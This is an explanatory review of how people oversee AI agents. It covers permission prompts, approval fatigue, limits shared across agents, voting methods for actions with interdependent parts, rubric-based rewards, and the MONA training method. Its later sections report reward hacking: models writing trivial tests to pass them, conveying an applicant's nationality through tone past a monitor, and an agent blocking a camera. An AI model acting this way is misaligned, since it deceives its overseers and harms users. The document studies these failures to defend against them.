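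These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work elsewhere. The 120 violations were five scripted variants of each of 24 scenarios, so they weren't independent cases. The monitor also had a complete and trustworthy record of events, which many real systems can't supply. With part of the record missing, it detected only 64% of cumulative violations. A reviewer might also trust a confident but false statement from the monitor, and Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people would notice the error.

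### What if each agent stays within its own limit?

Whether a step is acceptable can depend on earlier steps taken by a different agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The user's agent passes the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the user ends up with two items. A person who reviewed either purchase alone would find nothing wrong with it.

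Letting both agents see a shared count of purchases doesn't fully solve this. If both check the count before either has bought anything, both will see zero and go ahead. Zhou and Zhang's solution is a *shared reservation*. Before buying, an agent checks how much of the limit remains and reserves what it needs, in one indivisible step. Once the first agent has reserved the only permitted item, the second can't reserve another.

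More generally, if the overall limit is L, the system accepts a new reservation of size r only if

amount already used + amount already reserved + r ≤ L

The total then can't exceed L, however many agents take part. Dividing the limit among the agents in advance is simpler and also safe, but one agent may run out while another still has allowance left.

Reservations are harder to manage when the outcome of a purchase is unknown. Suppose an agent sends an order and the connection fails before the shop replies. If the agent tries again, it may buy a second item. The agent can avoid this by attaching the same identifier to both attempts, if the shop checks for duplicates. But the agent may instead change its plan, for example by splitting the order or using a different tool, and then the identifiers won't match. Until someone confirms what happened to the first order, the system should keep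 the reservation in place, because the agent may already have bought the item. Withdrawing the agent's permission would stop it from trying again, but wouldn't cancel an order the shop had already received.

Shared reservations can enforce numerical limits, such as a budget or a number of messages, but not an instruction like "send only summary totals".

### How often do people approve what an agent asks?

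Claude Code users approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time, though some may do so only to ask for changes.

These rates cover only the requests that people still see. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users have turned them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

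A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 97 of 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to include requests that a careful reviewer would refuse.

Anthropic studied step-by-step approval with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. During each tester's session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Missing history can't explain why the rest didn't, because the danger was visible in the prompt.

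However, the testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support making its automated reviewer the default. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

An independent experiment found more caution, though with different people and less obviously dangerous actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven actions 40.3% of the time. Some approvals may have been reasonable, since 88% of people approved a call to the airport to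 confirm a flight, which the user might well have welcomed.

Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the request. This rate isn't entirely comparable with that of the people who decided on everything, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a kind of action wasn't asked about it. But even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, the share of actions beyond the request that were stopped was about 20 percentage points lower in this group than among the people who decided on everything. Yan also assigned some people directly to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

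### Do people read less carefully over time?

*Habituation* is the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people.

In a survey of 107 software practitioners, 33.6% also said they had become less careful with permission requests over time (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*). Asked how they handle the requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. One developer interviewed for the study complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

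Some evidence suggests a similar change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

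Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. The fall in comments is consistent with both explanations, because better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. A direct measure of code quality would help separate the two, but they didn't have one.

Asking less often doesn't always make people more careful. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and people decided on the other 10. They approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the request, slightly more than the people who decided on all 18. A session of 18 prompts is probably too short for much habituation, which suggests that these approvals had other causes.

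### Do people lack the facts, or do they stop reading?

People approve unsafe requests both when they lack relevant facts and when they have them. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, and the rate fell sharply as people got more facts. But those who had every relevant fact still approved between a quarter and a third. They even approved 10 of 40 local violations with the log and 7 of 40 with the ledger. Each person made only 12 decisions, which left little time to become habituated, so they probably overlooked or misunderstood some of what was on the screen.

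Both problems also appear in reports from ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files and finds that the way people reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The two problems are connected because people who get hundreds of uninformative prompts have a strong reason to turn them off.

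People can also keep checking an agent's work and still miss important defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people who ran tests and inspected an agent's outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Focusing on such requests is a sensible way to catch local violations, but it works badly for cumulative ones. In the invoice case, the user expects the agent to send the auditor a file, so they have little reason to look closely at the request.

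Giving people more facts also takes more of their attention. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with the ledger. At that rate, someone who gets 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. If a developer replaces short prompts with fuller ones, more users may therefore turn them off.

Better displays can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

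Software can save reviewers' attention by deciding the clear cases. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents tend to offer automated AI checks as the only alternative to constant requests, and users can't always control those checks. Hossain and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a monitor sends a person only the cases it can't judge and explains what evidence is missing. In their test, the monitor was undecided at 8 of 240 points, so a reviewer would have read 8 requests instead of 240. But the reviewer would not have seen the seven violations that the monitor missed.

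## How can feedback record that one part depends on another?

If an action has ten yes/no parts, a reviewer who answers a separate question about each part records no dependence between them. Judging every combination would record every dependence, but there are 1,024 combinations and nobody will judge that many. Judging every pair takes 180 verdicts (45 pairs with four outcomes each) and would still miss a rule like the three colleagues' "Don't buy all three", because any two of their purchases were affordable. The methods below need fewer questions because someone has already identified which parts depend on which.

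### Approving a part on a condition

Barrot and Lang (2016), in *Conditional and Sequential Approval Voting on Combinatorial Domains*, let voters make their approval of one part depend on the state of other parts. The archive's owner could answer "delete copy A if B is kept, but keep A if B is deleted", and give the matching answer for copy B.

To combine such answers, Barrot and Lang take each possible outcome and count the parts on which it goes against the answer that applies. Their *conditional minisum* rule selects the outcome with the fewest of these disagreements, added up over all voters. For the archive's owner, the counts are:

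| Outcome | What the owner wants for A | What the owner wants for B | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | Delete | Delete | 2 |
| Delete A only | Delete | Keep | 0 |
| Delete B only | Keep | Delete | 0 |
| Delete both | Keep | Keep | 2 |

The rule therefore deletes one copy, though it needs a tie-break to choose which. The result is the same when three people share the archive and all give these answers, whereas acting on their separate approvals destroyed the archive.

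The rule counts disagreements but ignores how bad they are, so keeping both copies and deleting both get the same score. Careless wording can make this worse. Suppose the owner answers in shorthand, "delete A, and delete B only if A is kept." Deleting both copies now conflicts with one answer, while keeping both conflicts with two. If a fault forced the system to either keep both copies or delete both, following the rule would destroy the archive.

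Software must also check the conditions at the right time. If an agent handles both requests at once and finds that both copies exist, both conditions will seem to hold and it will delete both copies. The remedy, as with two agents that share a purchase limit, is to make the check and the deletion one indivisible step.

People could instead list every combination they approve. Barrot and Lang point out that people then lose their say on the remaining parts once the group has decided one part against them. In their example, a voter who hates fish and beer lists only menus without either. If the group chooses fish, none of her menus is left, and she can't say that she still doesn't want beer. With conditional approval, she could have answered "if it's fish, white wine".

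The number of answers needed for a part doubles with each other part it depends on, so a part that depends on k others needs 2ᵏ answers. If each of ten parts depends on two others, a reviewer gives 40 answers. A single part that depends on all nine others needs 512.

Barrot and Lang prove that finding the best outcome is NP-hard even if each voter has only one dependency, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A computer can check all 1,024 outcomes of a ten-part plan, but not all the outcomes of a hundred-part plan. In *On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control*, Markakis and Papasotiropoulos (2022) show that, under standard assumptions, fast exact methods exist only when the combined graph of everyone's dependencies is close to a tree, with few interlocking loops.

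Letting people make their vote on one part conditional on another also removes the incentive to be honest that separate votes give people with separable preferences. Barrot and Lang show that a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under conditional minisum, even with two voters and two yes/no parts.

### Asking the questions in the right order

A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) records the same kind of dependence in a diagram. Craig Boutilier and colleagues set out the method in 2004. *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2017) describes it as a graph with a table for each part. An arrow runs from part X to part Y if a person sometimes needs to know X to decide what they want for Y. The table for Y lists the person's preferred setting of Y for each combination of settings of the parts with arrows to Y. For the shopper who wants buns only with burgers,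 an arrow runs from burgers to buns.

If the arrows never form a circle, a single reviewer can settle each part after the parts it depends on, and ten questions are enough to find their favourite of the 1,024 outcomes. Any other outcome can be turned into this one by changing its parts to the chosen settings in the same order. Each change gives the reviewer the setting they prefer for that part, given the earlier parts and regardless of the later ones, so no change makes the outcome worse. When an agent chooses the order, the reviewer is guaranteed only that the result won't be worse than the default.

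The archive doesn't meet this condition, because the owner needs to know about B before deciding on A, and about A before deciding on B. The island trip has the same problem with the room and the ferry ticket. Two yes/no parts have 16 strict rankings that aren't separable. In 8 of these, only one part depends on the other, and the other 8 are circular like the archive and the island trip.

A CP-net and a conditional approval can also lead to opposite conclusions from the same answers. Suppose a user tells an agent to book a hall, and to order catering and chairs if and only if it books the hall. Conditional minisum ranks booking nothing above booking an empty hall, with neither catering nor chairs, because the empty hall conflicts with two of the user's answers and booking nothing conflicts with one. A CP-net ranks the empty hall higher, because the two outcomes differ only in whether the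 hall is booked, and the user's table for the hall always ranks booking it first. A developer who collects conditional answers should therefore explain to users whether "book the hall" means "even if you get nothing else".

*Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) extends the method to groups. The group votes on the first part, announces the result, then votes on the next part, and so on. This works as intended if the parts can be put in one order in which no voter's preference on a part depends on a later part. Voters can have different dependencies, as long as the arrows from all their graphs together don't form a circle. But if one reviewer's choice of supplier depends on the region and another's choice of region depends on the supplier, no order suits both.

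Lang and Xia prove that if voters share an order of parts and decide each yes/no part by majority vote, the group selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to any outcome that differs from it on a single part. Since later parts don't affect anyone's preference on that part, a majority will vote for the winner's setting when the group votes on it.

Without a shared order, people have to guess how the other parts will be decided. In one of Lang and Xia's examples, five people decide whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two prefer to build only the pool, two prefer to build only the court, and all four rank building both last. The fifth prefers to build both. If everyone votes on each project separately, based on their favourite outcome, both projects pass by three votes to two. If they vote on the pool first and then on the court,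 only the pool passes, and that outcome is everyone's first or second choice.

Voting in sequence works less well when there are more parts. In an example from Lang and Xia, two equal camps and one extra voter decide three parts in turn. On each part, everyone votes as if their favourite remaining outcome will follow. The group accepts all three parts, although every voter would prefer any of the four outcomes in which the first part is rejected. Voters know how every other part was decided only when they vote on the last one, and that vote can do little to correct the earlier ones.

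Even with a shared order, people may have a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose three people vote on whether to move to a new supplier and then on whether to buy extra backup storage. The first wants both but cares most about the backup. The other two disagree about the move, but both want the backup only if the company doesn't move. If everyone votes honestly, the move passes and the backup fails. The first person does better by voting against the move, because the move then fails and everyone supports the backup. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) show that when voters plan ahead in this way, changing the order can't completely prevent paradoxical results.

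Voting in sequence can also commit a group to a bad path. Suppose the first of ten votes is tied and, after the tie-break, people split evenly on each of the other nine parts. If the tie had gone the other way, they would have agreed on all nine. The chosen path then has ten times as many disagreements as the other. Barrot and Lang prove that this is the worst possible ratio for ten yes/no parts.

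In return, the method requires only ten answers from each person. *OPRA* (2020), an open-source voting system, already supports both CP-nets and voting in sequence. But knowing the earlier results doesn't help people whose preferences are separable. The three managers would still vote to cancel all three subscriptions, whatever the order of the votes, even if each loses 3 when their own tool is cancelled.

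### Letting people revise their votes

In *iterative voting*, people vote on every part, see the provisional result and can then change their votes. Nobody has to identify the dependencies in advance, because each person responds to the provisional result.

The three colleagues with money for two items show how this can help. Their first votes select the scanner, the printer and the projector, which together exceed the budget. The colleague who voted for the scanner and projector sees this and withdraws their vote for the scanner. The scanner now has one vote out of three, so the group buys the printer and projector and stays within budget. But the printer and projector are another colleague's favourite pair, so each colleague has a reason to wait for someone else to withdraw a vote.

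Revisions can also repeat in a cycle. Suppose the archive's owner first approves both deletions. Both copies would then be deleted, so the owner changes both answers to "keep". Now both copies would stay, so the owner changes both answers back. If the owner can change only one answer at a time, the process stops after one change, with one copy deleted. In a group, limiting people to one change at a time doesn't always prevent cycles, so the software needs a rule for when to stop.

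Clark Bowman, Jonathan Hodge and Ada Yu studied iterative voting in computer simulations in 2014. Simulations and laboratory experiments suggest that it can improve results for the group and prevent some of the paradoxes of separate votes. This evidence concerns people voting on proposals. With an agent's actions, the provisional result must remain a forecast, so the agent has to predict what each combination would do without carrying it out. Like voting in sequence, iterative voting doesn't help the managers, because none of them has a reason to change a vote.

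### Putting connected parts into one question

*Bundling* puts parts that affect one another into a single question. For the archive, the software would ask whether to delete neither copy, only A, only B or both. The owner picks only A or only B, without guessing or stating any conditions.

The bundle has to include all four options. If the only question is "delete both copies?", the owner refuses and the archive is safe, but the company keeps paying for a copy it doesn't need.

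Bundling saves the reviewer a lot of work if the bundles are small. Ten parts in five pairs give five questions with four options each, so the reviewer considers 20 options instead of 1,024. Groups of three, three and four parts give 8 + 8 + 16 = 32 options. But if every part affects every other, the only sound bundle contains all ten, and the reviewer must consider all 1,024 options.

The method is sound for a single reviewer only if the bundles are separable, meaning that the reviewer's ranking of the options in one bundle doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Suppose the agent also asks, in a separate bundle about maintenance, to reformat an old disk. The owner chooses to delete copy A and keep copy B, then approves the reformatting. If copy B is on that disk, reformatting it erases the archive. Bundling the two copies may even have made the loss harder to foresee, because it made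 the owner's choice about them look complete.

Lang and Xia note that voting in sequence also works with bundles of parts that aren't fully separable, provided that preferences within each bundle depend only on earlier bundles. The owner could therefore decide about both copies in one question and then decide how to use the space this frees. Bundling is often the best way to handle circular dependencies, since it puts each circle inside a single question.

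A group of people can still end up with a result that everyone likes less than another possible result, even when the bundles are separable. Benoît and Kornhauser's dictatorship theorem applies with as few as two bundles, because each has at least four options.

### How can a developer test for dependence?

A developer can test whether separate approvals are enough by asking for some whole-action judgments too:

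1. Collect a verdict on each part alone.
2. Use these verdicts to predict whether the person would accept various combinations.
3. Show the person a sample of those combinations and ask for a whole-action judgment on each.
4. Look for combinations where the judgment differs from the prediction.

In the archive case, the owner approves each deletion alone, so we predict that they will also accept "delete both". They refuse, so this one extra question reveals the dependence.

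People also make mistakes and change their minds, so the developer should ask some questions twice to measure how often the same question gets different answers. Scores are more informative than yes/no verdicts because they can show an interaction term that is too small to reverse a verdict in the sample but large enough to matter in another combination.

A random sample of combinations can easily miss a rare interaction. Suppose a ten-part plan is harmful only when four particular parts all go ahead. One in 16 combinations is then harmful, and a random sample of 50 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. But if only one of the 1,024 combinations is harmful, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of missing it.

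A test that finds no mismatches therefore puts only a loose upper limit on how common they are. If 300 random combinations all match the predictions, harmful combinations could still make up 1% of the total, since a sample of that size would miss them about 5% of the time. That uncertainty may be acceptable for small errors but not for severe ones. Suppose 999 actions in 1,000 gain 1 each and the other loses 10,000. The average value is then about −9, yet a random sample of 300 would include no harmful action about 74% of the time, and all the predictions would appear correct.

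Agents also don't choose combinations at random, and training can make them more likely to propose those that the combining rule overvalues. A developer should therefore sample the plans that agents propose, and always include the combination of all approved parts, since this is what the system will carry out. Combinations of irreversible parts deserve extra attention even if they are rare.

### Marking prerequisites in a training reward

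Rubrics for training language models contain dependencies too. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that gets credit for its use of evidence although its facts are wrong. Similarly, a penalty for omitting a medical warning makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. A plain sum of the rubric scores includes the credit and the penalty whether or not the conditions they depend on are met.

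Their method, GEAR, uses a graph of the criteria in each rubric. An arrow from one criterion to another means that the second should count fully only if the first is met. There are three kinds of arrow, each with a number λ for the share of the second criterion's score that remains when the first one fails:

- A weak prerequisite leaves 0.6.
- A strong prerequisite leaves 0.2.
- An activation condition, such as "the answer gives medical advice", leaves nothing.

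A judge gives each criterion i a score pᵢ from 0 to 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion is met. GEAR then works through the graph in order and calculates an adjusted score:

qᵢ = pᵢ × the product, over every criterion j with an arrow to i, of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose an answer scores 0.1 for choosing the right medicine and 0.9 for explaining clearly how to take it. If choosing the right medicine is a strong prerequisite, the explanation's score falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25. If it is a weak prerequisite, the explanation's score falls to 0.58. A plain sum would leave that score at 0.9.

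Lv and colleagues trained two open models on medical, writing and legal tasks, with three runs for each setting, and changed only how the reward combined the criteria. A separate judge then scored the results against the rubrics. Average scores on the three kinds of task were:

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same graph, all-or-nothing | 64.0 | 64.1 |
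| Conditions written into each criterion, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

More than half of the gain came from rewriting the criteria to state their conditions, which a developer can do without changing the formula. The all-or-nothing version did worse than a plain sum, although conjunctive grouping of criteria had helped in another experiment. Lv and colleagues suggest that this is because judges make mistakes, and one wrong "no" on a prerequisite removes all the credit that depends on it.

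These are rubric scores, which can rise while answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. People also compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which reward had produced them, and preferred GEAR's answers to the plain sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. But they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, so this wasn't an expert check of whether the medical or legal content was correct.

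In 300 cases that people had labelled, GEAR cut the average undeserved credit or penalty from 0.082 to 0.010, on a scale where 1 is the rubric's total positive weight. But it also removed some credit that answers deserved. Where the prerequisite was met, GEAR kept about 65% of the dependent criterion's score, while the all-or-nothing version kept 23%.

GEAR can't represent the archive example. In its graphs, failure on one criterion can only reduce how much another counts, but in the archive, success on one deletion makes the other harmful. GEAR can't represent the island trip either, because the room and the ticket are prerequisites for each other and GEAR removes arrows until no circles remain. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover circular relations, alternatives or criteria that exclude one another.

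### Who decides what depends on what?

The methods differ in who or what identifies the dependencies. With conditional approval, each voter states their own. With voting in sequence, the organiser has to find an order that suits everyone, and with bundling, a designer decides which parts belong together. In GEAR, a language model builds the dependency graph from the prompt and the rubric before training starts, without seeing any answers.

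People checked 180 of the arrows the model had drawn and judged 91.7% of them valid. The medical rubrics had about 11 arrows each, so at that rate a typical rubric would have roughly one invalid arrow. The check didn't measure how many arrows were missing. When Lv and colleagues rearranged the arrows at random, the first model's average score was 65.6, slightly below the plain sum's 66.4, so a bad graph can cancel the whole benefit.

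In GEAR, an unnecessary arrow takes credit away from good answers, while a missing one leaves undeserved credit in place. When people approve an agent's actions, an unnecessary arrow usually just adds questions, because the reviewer gives the same answer under each condition, but a missing arrow can lead to the loss of the archive. It therefore makes sense to include doubtful dependencies when asking people about irreversible actions, though too many can create circular dependencies or make the bundles unmanageably large.

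For an agent's actions, the graph also combines facts about the system, which the owner may not know, with what the owner wants, which software can't determine by inspecting the disk. For example, it is a fact about the system that copy B is on the disk the agent plans to reformat, but whether losing both copies matters depends on what the owner wants. A monitor like Hossain and colleagues', which tracks where files come from, could supply the facts, and the owner could then decide which of them matter. The agent could supply them too, but if it has misunderstood the task or is following instructions hidden in a document, it may leave out the connection that would have led the owner to refuse.

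## Does judging the whole action work better?

The obvious alternative to separate approvals is to ask about the complete action. The archive's owner refuses when asked "delete both copies?", and the traveller accepts when asked about the room and the ferry ticket together. Neither has to notice or explain how the parts depend on each other, because the value of the whole already includes every interaction. A single reviewer who understands the action and knows what they want also won't approve something worse than the default, because they are comparing the whole action with the default.

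But people often don't understand the whole action, and learning enough to judge it can be expensive. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They estimated that having people read an entire book before judging or writing a summary would cost more than 50 times as much per example as their method, which gave people only short pieces of text. For technical work, extra time to review the action may not be enough. Approving a large change to a payment system may require knowledge of security, accounting and tax law, and an overall "yes" from someone who knows only one of these means little.

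One striking feature can also sway a reviewer's judgment of the whole action. Someone who reads that a plan will save $50,000 may pay little attention to the line about sharing customer records with a contractor. A separate question about privacy would at least make them look at that line.

A refusal of the whole action also doesn't show what to change. If exactly one of ten parts is the problem, the agent can find it by repeatedly proposing half of the parts not yet ruled out, which takes at most four more judgments. But this search fails if the problem is a combination of parts. For example, if two archive deletions are unacceptable only together and the agent puts one in each half of its plan, the owner approves both halves.

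For long or technical tasks, researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge the parts separately and still get a good overall result. Each method relies on an assumption about how the parts combine.

### Approving whatever the overseer would rate highest

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. At each step, such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano argued that mistakes in setting one up would usually make it unhelpful, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its user.

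He expected a coherent overseer to approve of the behaviour that highly rated steps add up to. Coherence matters because someone like the self-torturer can sincerely prefer each step to the one before and still hate the result.

The ratings must also reflect how much is at stake, which yes/no approvals can't do. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the detour has the higher expected rating, so the agent takes it.

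### Giving each judge one piece

*Factored cognition* is the idea that a group can do complex thinking even if each member sees only a small piece of the problem. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested it on arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The rule for combining these judgments required every step to hold, so one weak step was enough to reject the claim.

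The judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. The arguments had about four steps on average, so the acceptance rate for true claims is roughly what we would expect if each step of a sound argument had an 80% chance of passing (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). But Ought chose the cut-offs for counting a step as weak after seeing the data. With other cut-offs, the share of accepted claims that were true fell from 91% to 60%.

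Some errors came from the division itself. One claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review, and no short quotation could convey it. Another reviewer praised a film in a paragraph where no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality. These cases violated the method's assumption that anything that could overturn a step will fit inside that step.

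Wu and colleagues made a similar assumption about books. Their version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People judged each summary only against the text it summarised, and training rewarded each summary separately.

Two people read each of 40 popular books and rated the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but the model's summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. They often read like a list of events and lacked coherence. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any earlier stage. Factual mistakes in the early summaries also carried through to the final one, so that drop doesn't measure interaction alone.

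Other errors clearly came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage as input and described a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also mention details that matter only later, as in a mystery, and love or resentment that builds up through details too small to include in a chapter summary.

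The model could read only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words. Current models can take in a whole novel, so they no longer need to build a summary from passages. But people still have to read the book to check the summary. When they do, they can judge the whole fairly well. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better.

Separate judgments work much better in mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed giving models feedback on each step of their reasoning, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied this further in 2023. If every step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, the conclusion is correct, so approving all the steps amounts to approving the whole. The judge must still be very reliable. If a judge is right about each step 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, every verdict on a 50-step solution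 will be right only about 60% of the time.

An agent's actions carry no such guarantee, as the invoice case showed.

### Rewarding each step for its expected usefulness

Feedback on steps can also fail because of how training uses it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives earlier steps credit for rewards that arrive later. A model can then learn steps that look good to the judge and also set up an undeserved high reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *multi-step reward hack* if the high reward requires at least two of the steps. The steps interact in a way that raises the model's score and harms the user.

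MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the model to choose each step by the sum of two numbers:

immediate reward + an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later

Rewards from later steps don't count. The model therefore gains nothing from preparing a trick unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer.

The forecast also solves the problem of the island trip. An overseer who expects the agent to buy a ferry ticket next rewards it for booking the room, but the traveller is still worse off if the ferry sells out before the agent buys one.

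Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent choosing steps in this way behaves optimally overall if the forecast is the true expected value of continuing optimally. They also prove that if the forecast assumes a particular expert will take over after the present step, the agent does at least as well as that expert would have done alone.

The second result holds because, starting with the expert doing the whole task, replacing the expert's steps with the agent's one at a time from the first never lowers the expected value. Each of the agent's steps is at least as good as the expert's own would have been, assuming the expert continues afterwards. Both results measure value by the reward the developer specified, so they don't protect against a mistake in that reward.

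### What happened when MONA was tested?

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both methods in each.

In one setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the programs scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on separate, high-quality tests.

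In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor hardly ever detected this. With MONA, changing the nationality on an application made no difference to the model's performance.

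The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent could get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In the version that trained a neural network, the ordinary agent did this 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these figures from the project's released data.

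The coding result also shows how whole-action judgments can fail. Ordinary training rewarded the model for the final outcome, but the model had helped write the test of that outcome. Judging the whole action protects people only if the judge can tell whether the action is good or merely looks good.

### The cost of relying on a forecast

An overseer can't reward a step for advantages they don't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it.

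Using actual outcomes to improve the forecasts brings the original problem back. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result in place of the forecast. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to it. The overseer has to judge in advance whether a step seems sensible, without using its results as a reward.

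In the grid, adding random errors to the forecast made the agent less likely to complete the task. Letting it plan over more steps helped, but planning too far ahead brought back the trick with the camera. Even with large errors, the agent did the task properly for some range of planning lengths, though a developer who can't detect the trick would have difficulty finding that range.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the coding task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. But with smaller steps, more depends on the forecast. The researchers considered MONA unnecessary for early-2025 systems and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

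In the grid experiments, the forecast came from a known good solution, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Heath replaced it with simple models trained to predict whether each step would lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick. The best run produced no hacking, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. That is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and Heath ran most settings only once. Nobody yet knows whether longer training would restore the agent's performance or the hacking.

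### Why voting on whole actions can fail

A group that votes on complete actions avoids combining majorities made up of different people, but it faces other difficulties.

When people vote on whole plans, their votes can be split among too many combinations. Suppose 11 people vote for their favourite version of a plan with three possible changes. Three want no changes, two want all three, and each of the three pairs of changes has two supporters. "No changes" wins with three votes, even though eight of the 11 people want at least two changes. Majority votes on each change separately would have accepted all three, each by six votes to five. Ten possible changes give 1,024 versions, so a small group may not give any version more than one vote.

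Comparing whole plans two at a time avoids this, but majorities can run in a circle, as they did for the managers. Suppose three reviewers rank plans P, Q and R as follows:

| Reviewer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |

Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. If the group first compares P with Q and then the winner with R, it chooses R. If it starts with Q and R, it chooses P, so whoever sets the order can decide the result.

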